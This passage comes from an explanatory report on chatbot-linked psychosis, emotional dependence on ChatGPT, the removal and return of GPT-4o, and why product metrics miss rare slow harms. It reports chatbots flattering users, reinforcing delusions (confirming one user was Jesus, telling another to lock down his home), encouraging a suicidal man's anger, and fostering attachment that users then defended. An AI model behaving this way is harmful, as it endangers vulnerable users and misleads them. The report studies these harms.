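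Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 24 entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o, or any other particular model, made things worse, because chatbot use was growing quickly in those years and doctors who had read about such cases may have started asking patients about chatbots.

A chatbot may be one of several factors in a psychosis, though both sides of the argument tend to assume that it is either the cause or irrelevant. Psychiatrists commonly attribute psychosis to stress acting on a predisposition, and *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) adds the chatbot to the list of possible stresses. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes that a user's vulnerabilities and habits combine with the chatbot's sycophancy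 and its tendency to make things up. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review from September 2026, distinguishes four roles a chatbot could play: setting off new symptoms, amplifying early ones, helping to develop the delusion, or simply being its subject.

The evidence is strongest that chatbots amplify and co-write delusions. Transcripts show them doing both, and the statistical model and the simulations support this. It is much less certain that a chatbot can set off a psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Brooks is among the better candidates for such a case, since he had no psychiatric history and recovered once he stopped believing ChatGPT. But his cannabis use complicates the case, and the professionals disagree about whether he was psychotic at all.

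Even if a chatbot only amplifies existing delusions, the harm is serious enough for a company to address. Nolan also recounts the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, who came to believe in April 2025 that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside ChatGPT. When he wrote that he planned to provoke the police into shooting him, ChatGPT at first appeared to encourage his anger and only later urged him to seek help. Police shot him dead that day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. Taylor was ill before any of this, and OpenAI told Rolling Stone that the stakes were higher because ChatGPT can feel so personal to vulnerable people.

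Doctors are unlikely to raise the alarm quickly. The 28 patients classed as having AI psychosis made up 0.013 percent of those in the records. The true share is probably higher, since a doctor learns about a patient's chatbot use only by asking or being told. But at the recorded rate, a psychiatrist with a thousand patients would have about a one-in-eight chance of having seen even one case.

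## Emotional dependence on chatbots

Emotional dependence is harder to define than a delusion, and harder for a company to recognise as a fault, because someone who would rather talk to ChatGPT than to their husband has made no factual mistake that anyone could correct. Allan Brooks's belief in his mathematics, by contrast, was false, and a second chatbot helped him see that.

### Dependence, heavy use and comfort

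A person is emotionally reliant on a chatbot when their attachment to it harms their relationships or well-being, or leads them to neglect their obligations. Heavy use or comfort alone does not amount to emotional reliance. A programmer may work with a chatbot for six hours a day and happily switch to a competitor's the next week, and a widower who talks to ChatGPT for twenty minutes every evening may sleep better and still see his friends. Most of the harm from emotional reliance happens outside the conversation, where the company cannot see it.

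Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, graded attachment and reliance separately in a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. In shortened form, their scale runs as follows:

| Grade | Attachment | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Pleasant routines, but independent self-worth | Habitual checking, but normal functioning |
| Moderate | The chatbot replaces a relationship ("you understand me better than anyone") | Distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and difficulty functioning |
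| Severe | "I don't know who I am without you" | The user cannot get through the day without it |

The mild grade of attachment describes comfort or habit. Emotional reliance begins around the moderate grade, where the chatbot takes the place of a person. The reliance column can also apply to someone who feels no affection for the chatbot, such as a person who cannot answer an email without asking it first.

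### ChatGPT's heaviest voice users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of emotional dependence in spring 2025. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined how people were already using ChatGPT. It focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud, because the researchers expected speech to encourage emotional use. Starting in late 2024, they identified the 1,000 heaviest voice users each day, tracked them from then on, and compared them with randomly chosen voice users.

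To protect privacy, the team had a language model, rather than staff, read more than 3 million conversations. The model answered up to 25 questions about each one, such as whether the user was seeking support or whether ChatGPT had used a pet name.

The heavy users showed more signs of emotional use on every question, and more than twice as many on some. But among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, most showed a given sign rarely or never. The top tenth showed signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most heavy users' conversations stayed about as emotional or became slightly less so, while a small group's became more emotional. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in those people's lives had caused the increase.

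They also surveyed both groups in November 2024 and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend or found talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face. Heavy users were slightly more likely to hold these views and to be upset by changes in ChatGPT's voice or personality. People who called ChatGPT a friend also showed more signs of emotional use in their conversations, which suggests that the automated questions detected real emotional use.

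The survey reached only people who chose to answer a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, although voice mode had at first been available only on phones. Selecting heavy users by their voice messages also left out a large group, since someone who typed to ChatGPT for four hours a night would not have counted.

### The four-week trial

The second study was a randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person at random to one of three versions:

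- ordinary text
- a neutral voice with a professional manner
- an engaging voice with a more expressive and responsive manner

Each participant also had one of three tasks. Some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology, and the rest could talk about anything. The versions and tasks combined to make nine conditions, with about 109 people in each.

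Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. The dependence questions covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use meant compulsive use that harmed the person's life.

The table gives the main results, adjusted for people's starting scores, age, gender and time spent with the chatbot. A dash means that Fang and colleagues did not highlight a difference.

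| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice against text | Engaging voice against text | Personal against open topics | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | – | +0.03 (not significant) | – | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

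The first three columns of numbers compare randomly assigned groups. The last column shows how each outcome varied with the time people chose to spend using the chatbot, so its numbers are only correlations and are weaker evidence of cause and effect.

The differences between the randomised groups were small. Early in the trial, people's dependence scores had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 0.73. The largest effect in the table was 0.11 points less dependence with the engaging voice than with text, which is about 15 percent of that standard deviation. Either voice changed loneliness by at most about 5 percent of a standard deviation.

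Surprisingly, the engaging voice was associated with less dependence than text. In her complaint against Character.AI, by contrast, Megan Garcia treats realistic voices and other human mannerisms as a cause of attachment. One reason for the result may be that the text version was the most emotional of the three. About 47 percent of its messages expressed empathy, compared with 43 percent for the engaging voice and 29 percent for the neutral one.

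The researchers' adjustment for time spent is another reason for caution, because it can bring back the kind of difference between groups that random assignment was meant to remove. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average, the neutral voice for 5.6, and the text version for 4.4. The adjustment compares people who spent equally long with different versions. Six minutes a day was typical for the engaging voice but long for the text version, so it matched typical voice users with unusually keen text users.

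The advantage of the voices also faded with heavier use. Among people who spent longer with the chatbot each day, those who used the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than those who used text.

Heavy use was associated with worse results on all four measures. As in the cases of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, heavy use could be a cause of these problems or a result of them. Adjusting for participants' starting scores helps distinguish the two, but it cannot account for events during the study, such as a breakup in the second week. Phang and colleagues also found that participants who were lonelier at the start tended to have more emotional conversations.

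The trial provides better evidence that design can affect how long people talk, because the researchers assigned the designs at random. Among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. The engaging design therefore led to more use, and more use was associated with more dependence. But the engaging voice did not itself produce more dependence than text, so the trial does not establish that an engaging design makes people dependent.

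On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, and they note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so the starting score included any attachment that formed in the first few days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, only 981 finished.

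The trial's biggest limitation is how little people used the chatbot. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. According to his parents' complaint, Adam Raine was averaging 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, about eight times as much as the trial's heaviest user. The small effects are good news for people who chat for five minutes a day, but they provide little evidence about people who use chatbots as much as he did.

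### High ratings for conversations that may do harm

A dependent user can look like an ideal customer to a company that counts return visits. Suppose one man uses a chatbot to plan a difficult conversation with his brother, reconciles with him, and doesn't open the app again for a month. Another talks to it every night because he has stopped calling his brother. The company will score the second man higher. If an update then encourages him to call his brother, his visits will fall and the update will look like a failure. OpenAI judged HH, its flattering update, partly by ratings and patterns of use.

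Sharma and colleagues studied harms that users' ratings miss. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgments, or leading them to act against their values. Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, they graded the potential for such harm rather than the harm itself. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In a validation check, the main model's grades were within one level of human graders' more than 95 percent of the time.

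Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues treated attachment and reliance as conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, not as disempowerment itself, and the potential for harm tended to rise with both. In conversations with moderate or severe attachment, users most often treated Claude as a therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. About a quarter of users with moderate or severe reliance seemed to have no working support from other people.

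The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were also above average when the user had visibly adopted a false belief. They were well below average when the user had acted on Claude's words, for example by sending a message it had written, and showed signs of regret. People rate a chatbot poorly for harm they recognise, but they may be grateful to it if they don't realise it has misled them.

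This is only indirect evidence about dependence, because the ratings concern distorted beliefs and delegated decisions. Claude's classifiers also analyzed each conversation separately, so they could not detect an attachment growing over months. Still, dependence seems likely to produce the same pattern, as the delighted emails to Altman in March 2025 suggest.

Instead of training directly on users' ratings, companies can use a preference model, as Anthropic does. The model learns to predict which answers people would prefer and scores new ones accordingly. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and scored them with a standard preference model. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed how common disempowering answers were. That is better than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but a company that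 wanted fewer such answers would have to aim for that separately.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

The conflict between users' satisfaction and their welfare became public on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. According to Wu, OpenAI also said GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". For users who relied on GPT-4o in that way, replacing it partly corrected a harm.

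When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users experienced it as a bereavement. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of people posted protests and petitions within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English speakers' reactions, quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" and asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model.

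Within 24 hours, OpenAI reversed its decision to remove GPT-4o, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow, likely for good* (2026) adds that the model came back for paying subscribers.

Only some of the protesters were emotionally attached to the model. Lai and a second researcher read 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August and found attachment in about 27 percent of them. About 13 percent described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model, and some posts described both. Many posts objected to losing the choice itself. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Lai concluded that the forced change turned private grievances into a collective protest, but the posts can show only that complaints about lost choice and demands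 for rights tended to occur together.

The posts came from just 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate their grief. The posts also show attachment more clearly than emotional reliance, because someone can mourn a chatbot and still have a job and a family. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's more worrying interpretation that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, making the attachment itself a safety problem.

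The episode shows a weakness in learning from user feedback, which matters for the engineering claim. OpenAI responded to complaints in August as quickly as it had in April, but the August complaints were about a colder chatbot, and the company restored a model that it had itself associated with unhealthy reliance. A company that treats complaints as a sign of a fault will have trouble making any fix that dependent users dislike.

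The reversal may still have been right, because abruptly removing something people depend on can hurt them, as the families' lawyers feared when Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors. Lai recounts that many users were left "distraught" when the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play in 2023. When another companion service, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion elsewhere, so withdrawing a product may only move the attachment to a different company.

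The longer a company takes to notice that users rely on a model emotionally, the more people it will also hurt by withdrawing it. OpenAI withdrew HH before many people could become attached to its particular manner, but GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 Replika users by Skjuve and colleagues, who found that users' relationships with the chatbot generally formed gradually through continued conversation.

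### The final retirement

After August, OpenAI first restricted GPT-4o and later removed it. In late September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Users attached to GPT-4o could still select it, but another model might answer when they were most upset. In November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts under the name roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

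On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to change how they worked and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". By then, only 0.1 percent of users were choosing it each day.

The group still using GPT-4o may have been larger than the 0.1 percent figure suggests. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and 0.1 percent of 800 million is 800,000. OpenAI did not give the total behind its percentage, and the number of daily users would be lower. But if only paying subscribers could select GPT-4o, its share among them was higher than 0.1 percent.

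The retirement went ahead as planned. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April. Outside developers lost access on 17 February to the version ChatGPT had used, according to Wu, but they could still use one from November 2024.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o for the final time 190 days after first removing it. In between, it built newer models that users could make warmer or more enthusiastic, and it said the protest had helped shape them. These options gave people who missed GPT-4o some of what they wanted, but may also have made it easier to become attached to the newer models. OpenAI's announcement did not mention emotional reliance.

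### Former users in court

While some users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, others sued over harm they said it had caused. Paul Hebert, who has worked in technology for three decades, filed a 54-page complaint against OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 6 May 2026, without a lawyer. According to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*, he alleges that ChatGPT caused or worsened a psychological crisis between March and August 2025, and that in May 2025 GPT-4o told him to lock down his home.

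Hebert describes this as dependence, and *Tech Veteran Launches First Survivor-Led Organization for AI Chatbot Psychological Harm*, a press release from AI Recovery Collective, the group he founded, calls it "AI chatbot dependency". But Grater and Haworth's podcast episode about him, *When AI Chatbots Convince You You're Being Watched*, describes him using ChatGPT for weeks, often for several hours at a time, until it convinced him he was under surveillance. His case also involves apparent delusions. The two harms can reinforce each other, since a person who trusts a chatbot above everyone else has fewer people to check its claims with.

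He also alleges that he wrote to OpenAI four times between June and August 2025 to say he was suicidal, and got no response. If so, OpenAI missed a harm that a user had reported directly, as it had with Brooks. Tech Observer reported that OpenAI had not publicly commented on the complaint.

A second complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), explicitly alleges that OpenAI "deliberately designed GPT-4o to foster emotional dependence". Lines, who has bipolar disorder, called the chatbot his "bestie", and it allegedly promised to be with him "forever and always" and confirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ. The quoted replies, if accurate, show that the chatbot encouraged attachment, but not that anyone at OpenAI intended it to.

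### Whether adults may choose such attachments

Some of the people who wanted GPT-4o back would deny that they needed protection. Adults form one-sided attachments to celebrities and fictional characters, and arrange their lives around religions and pets, without anyone asking a company to stop them. In an earlier interview study by Skjuve and colleagues, 18 Replika users described relationships that could be rewarding, partly because the chatbot seemed accepting and nonjudgmental. Without a chatbot, a housebound person with no living relatives may have nobody to talk to.

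OpenAI has moved towards this view. In its January announcement, it promised a version of ChatGPT for over-18s based on "treating adults like adults". Sharma and colleagues also do not treat all deference as harm. They note that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority, and that the high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations might reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

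The argument is strongest for someone who knows what they are choosing and would still endorse it later. Chatbot users often don't choose that way. Adam Raine was sixteen and started by using a chatbot for geometry, and nobody ever asked him whether he wanted a confidant. Even with an adult, by the time they are attached enough for that question to matter, the attachment may be affecting their answer. A user's wish to keep GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence that it was good for them.

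A chatbot also differs from a friend or a pet in that a company owns it, earns money from the user's continued interest, and can change or withdraw it at two weeks' notice. Respecting adults' choices would mean explaining these conditions before the attachment forms, and it is also a reason to avoid sudden removals, even those meant to protect users. Sharma and colleagues see the greatest potential for harm where people defer to an AI without informed consent or adequate safeguards. A company could provide for both without forbidding anyone's attachment, but it would first have to identify which users are becoming dependent, and it can't do that from their ratings.

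## Why ordinary product measurements miss rare harms that build slowly

Besides looking at ratings, a company can search users' messages for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in spring 2025, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company had not yet begun to search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

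### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

By the autumn, OpenAI had started estimating how many of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show three kinds of sign, and it published the estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, the figure the Australian Psychological Society used when it reported the first two totals.

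| Sign | Percent of weekly users | Percent of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07 | 0.01 | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 | 0.05 (includes implicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 | 0.03 | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the totals can't be added together.

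These figures do not measure harm that ChatGPT caused, because they count a man who was already psychotic when he opened the app the same as one who became deluded while using it. They also do not distinguish someone who mentioned a suicide plan once from someone who had mentioned one every night since January. Over a year, the number of people showing signs of psychosis or mania could be anywhere from 560,000, if they were the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week.

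Judging whether the rates are high requires knowing how many of these people would have shown similar signs without a chatbot. Population surveys give a rough idea. In the US government's 2022 survey on drug use and health, about 1.5 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them spent about five weeks planning and told ChatGPT about it in each of those weeks, the weekly rate would be about 0.15 percent, the same as OpenAI's. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which is nearly five times OpenAI's weekly rate for psychosis and mania together.

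Ordinary illness could therefore account for both rates, but the comparison is too rough to rule out harm from ChatGPT. Its users are not a representative sample of American adults, and many people with a suicide plan or a delusion would never mention it to a chatbot. If ChatGPT had caused a tenth of the cases of psychosis and mania, or 56,000 people a week, the rate without it would have been 0.063 percent instead of 0.07, and surveys are not nearly precise enough to detect that difference. Attachment to ChatGPT can't be compared with a rate from a world without it, because nobody could be attached to it there. We would need to know how lonely the same people would otherwise have been.

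National death statistics also can't reveal a small effect. The United States records roughly 49,000 suicides a year, and that number varies by a couple of hundred by chance alone. If chatbots caused 100 more, the increase would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. If they also dissuaded 100 other people from suicide, the total would not rise.

### What later figures add

OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that later estimates might not be comparable with earlier ones. The estimates also do not separate teenagers from adults. Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that OpenAI released its first report on teen use a year later.

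Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 Claude conversations in December 2025. This category is broader than any of OpenAI's, and the rate is per conversation rather than per person. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues did not attribute the rise to any model.

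*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports a rate of 0.013 percent among psychiatric patients, which is hardly comparable with OpenAI's estimates, although the paper treats them as consistent. The hospital researchers used more than three years of notes to count patients whose psychosis was described as made worse by a chatbot, while OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs of psychosis in one week, whatever the cause.

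The hospital study is more useful for comparing patients. Of the 28 with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 psychotic patients who had used AI neutrally. This suggests that people may be especially vulnerable early in an illness. But doctors probably ask more about recent habits when a patient first becomes ill, so they may have learned of more chatbot use in that group. The researchers judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in only 3 of the 28 and amplified existing ones in 18.

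### An A/B test with 100,000 users in each group

A company doesn't need to know the background rate if it compares two randomly chosen groups, because illness unrelated to the chatbot should be equally common in both. But detecting a rare harm requires very large groups. Suppose OpenAI gives a new version of ChatGPT to 100,000 people for a week while another 100,000 keep the old one, and accurately counts every case of apparent psychosis or mania. At a rate of 0.07 percent, it should expect about 70 cases in the old-version group. If the new version raises the rate by 20 percent, it should expect about 84 in the other group, or 14 more.

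Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Counts of rare events vary by roughly the square root of the expected number, so the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(70 + 84) ≈ 12.4

The 14 extra cases are little more than one standard error. Analysts usually want almost two, or about 24 extra cases here, before they treat a difference as real, and the test has only about a one-in-five chance of finding that many. If OpenAI then released the new version to 800 million people, about 112,000 more of them would show signs of psychosis or mania every week.

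The same test would be very good at measuring how often people come back. If half of all users return the next day, groups of this size can reliably detect a change of less than one percentage point. A company could therefore find that a new version was more engaging while learning almost nothing about whether it made people ill. OpenAI was in a similar position with HH in April 2025. It had clear results on user preferences but no count of delusions.

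A small sample is the easiest of these obstacles to remove. With about 620,000 people in each group, a one-week test would detect the 20 percent rise four times out of five, and OpenAI has far more users than that. Running the smaller test for six weeks would help less than it seems, because many of the people counted as cases in the second week would already have been counted in the first.

No A/B test, however large, can detect harm that two versions cause equally, because the test measures only the difference between them. HH replaced a version that many users already found too flattering.

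### A detector that is wrong more often than right

In practice, nobody can count the cases perfectly. Suppose a company's software catches 95 percent of users with real signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, about 70 have real signs, and the software catches 66.5 of them on average. It also flags about 100 of the other 99,930. The share of flagged users who really show signs is

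66.5 ÷ (66.5 + 99.9) ≈ 0.40

When the condition it looks for is rare, software that wrongly flags only one healthy user in a thousand can still be wrong in six out of ten flags. OpenAI made the same point by comparing its task to testing for a rare disease. At 800 million weekly users, the software would flag about 1.3 million people a week, 800,000 of them wrongly, and still miss 28,000 people it should have flagged. Spending five minutes on each flagged person would require about 2,800 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

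Real detectors have done worse than this imaginary one. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter made by Verily, the health technology company where most of them worked. On 1,800 simulated messages, half of which described a crisis, the filter caught 99.0 percent of the crises and correctly passed 99.2 percent of the other messages. They calculated that if one message in 200 were a crisis, 38 percent of the filter's flags would be right. On a second set of messages, the filter wrongly flagged 14 percent of the harmless ones, which would reduce the share of correct flags to 3.4 percent at the same crisis rate.

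OpenAI's moderation software had the opposite weakness. On the simulated messages it raised one false alarm but missed 523 of the 900 crises, partly because it was not designed to detect some of the categories, such as psychosis. One false alarm in 900 messages is about 0.1 percent, the rate in the example, but a detector with three times that rate would do as well about a quarter of the time. Researchers would need to check many thousands of ordinary messages to establish that the false-alarm rate is as low as 0.1 percent.

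False alarms matter less if a company only wants a total, because it can subtract the number it expects. But to do that, it has to know its error rate very precisely. If the imaginary software wrongly flagged 0.12 percent of healthy users, and the company still assumed 0.1 percent, its corrected estimate would be about 30 percent too high, which is a larger error than the 20 percent rise in the A/B test. OpenAI's announcement does not give error rates for its detectors, so outsiders can't tell how far off its estimates might be.

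The two problems also make each other worse. If the company used this software to count cases in the A/B test, its chance of noticing the 20 percent rise would fall from about one in five to about one in nine.

### Harm that takes months

Both examples cover a single week, whereas Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer used their chatbots for months. Companies replace their models faster than that, and Adam used four successive updates of GPT-4o. If a version does harm that appears only after three months, both groups in its A/B test will probably be using a newer version by then.

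To look for harms that build slowly, a company can keep a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout, on an older version for, say, six months. But people in the holdout also go without improvements, including any that would make the chatbot safer.

Tests before release can also be too short to catch these harms. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that newer multi-turn tests tend to stop at five turns, whereas harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. Its clinicians recommend checking short tests against much longer conversations and recording when a worrying pattern first appears, instead of grading only the last reply.

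Researchers can use simulated users to study rare harms because they can simulate a crisis in every conversation. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent AI research lab, published an evaluation with more than 50,000 simulated conversations across 77 model variants, totaling just over a million messages, or about 20 per conversation. Allan Brooks's conversation took 36 messages to turn grandiose, so even a test this large might end its conversations too early to catch a case like his.

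### Evidence split across conversations

Sharma and colleagues graded each conversation separately to protect privacy. Studies that do this miss patterns across a user's conversations, which would be the best evidence for detecting a rare harm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary user has a mildly worrying conversation on 10 percent of evenings, and a user who is becoming psychotic has one on 60 percent. A single worrying evening is then six times as likely for the second user. But because only 0.07 percent of users are in that group, the chance that this user is one of them rises to just 0.4 percent. If eight of the past fourteen evenings were worrying and six were not, the odds become

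0.0007 × 6⁸ × (0.4 ÷ 0.9)⁶ ≈ 9 to 1

That is a probability of about 90 percent. This is an overestimate because the calculation treats each evening as independent, and a grieving person may have two bad weeks without being ill. Even so, two weeks of weak signals can be more informative than one message that a detector classifies very accurately.

OpenAI could have linked conversations in this way, since it was already using people's past chats to personalise ChatGPT's replies. It has since tested short safety summaries that give the model context from earlier in a user's chats, including across separate conversations. It has also used AI judges to review millions of conversations for faults, a method that doesn't depend on anyone complaining. OpenAI says some of the faults the judges found seemed imperceptible to users.

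### Outcomes outside the product, and privacy

The most serious outcomes may never appear in a conversation. Whether a user dies, goes into hospital or gets bored, the company sees the same inactive account. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that people can also deteriorate, by losing sleep or withdrawing from others, without the chatbot writing anything unsafe. Two people in very different states of mind may write similar words, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

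Sharma and colleagues looked for harm that had actually happened. They found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. They think the true rates are higher, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to mention it.

Hospitals have records of who became ill, which chatbot companies lack, but they don't have the chats. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes asking patients to donate their transcripts and linking these to records of admissions, medication and self-harm. Researchers could also ask people after a conversation how certain they feel and how strongly they want to continue, then find out how they slept. Some volunteers could take part in supervised experiments with different chatbot settings, which could provide evidence of cause that neither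 the company nor the hospital can get alone.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations. To protect privacy, Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and they received only totals and summaries. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and the mistake was hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. The *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, so the results will overstate harm.

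The same privacy protections can also hide rare harms. Anthropic's system drops any group of conversations that is too small, and the company plans to raise the minimum substantially. If severe potential to distort beliefs is as common as Sharma and colleagues found, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 190 cases, and the system could drop some themes among them for being too small. Each study draws a fresh random sample, so researchers cannot follow anyone over time. Anthropic says it would have to revisit its privacy safeguards before supporting such research.

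These restrictions limit outsiders more than the companies. OpenAI could have run larger and longer tests, and linked each user's conversations, without giving anyone else access to them. It cannot learn what happened to people's health without consent from them or their families. Asking for consent will skew the results, because someone who believes a security agency is watching him, as Brooks did, is unlikely to volunteer his chats for a study of delusions.

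## Repairs for risk that builds over time, and how well they work

From August 2025, OpenAI made several changes to how ChatGPT answered people in distress, although it could not tell how many people ChatGPT had harmed. The results are the best evidence for the engineering claim in cases of slow harm. Newer models reinforce delusions and assist with self-harm much less often than GPT-4o did, and outside researchers have confirmed this. Users' attachment to the chatbot and problems in very long conversations have been harder to fix.

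### GPT-5 and the October 2025 update

The first repair was GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. Later that month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25 percent less often than GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained it with a method called safe completions, which teaches a model to answer as much of a request as is safe. In the same statement, the company admitted that safeguards could weaken in long conversations and described a gap in what they covered. If a user who hadn't slept for two nights said they were invincible and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the idea by asking curious questions.

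An update on 3 October dealt with conversations like that one. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies on psychosis and mania, on suicide and self-harm, and on emotional reliance. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating ChatGPT's. OpenAI estimated that in real use, replies that fell short of the guides became 65 percent less common for psychosis, mania, suicide and self-harm, and about 80 percent less common for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the baseline for this comparison as the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August.

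The company also used test conversations it had chosen because models were likely to handle them badly. Software graded the August and October versions of GPT-5, and clinicians compared the October version with GPT-4o.

| Subject | Good replies in August (software) | Good replies in October (software) | Fall in bad replies since GPT-4o (clinicians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
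| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

In the automatic grading, bad replies about psychosis and mania fell from 73 percent to 8 percent, a drop of 89 percent. The clinicians found a drop of only 39 percent, even though they were comparing GPT-5 with an older model that OpenAI considered worse. The two tests may have used different conversations, which could explain the gap. But OpenAI also based both the training and the automatic grading on its own guides, so the model may have learned to give replies that the software rates more highly than a psychiatrist would. The clinicians' figures are probably safer to rely on, though the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 percent of replies.

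OpenAI built a separate test from long conversations in which users asked for self-harm instructions, and estimated that its latest models stayed reliable in more than 95 percent of them. It also added tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard set it runs on every new model. HH, the flattering update, was released without any test for sycophancy, so the added tests repaired the company's process as well as one model.

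All these figures are ratings of ChatGPT's replies, and none shows whether users became less dependent or less deluded. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they would rather talk to AIs than to people. ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to the good things people give them, "not replace them". That is a better answer than telling a lonely boy "You're not invisible to me", but a user could get replies like it every night and still not spend any more time with people.

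### Parental controls and age prediction

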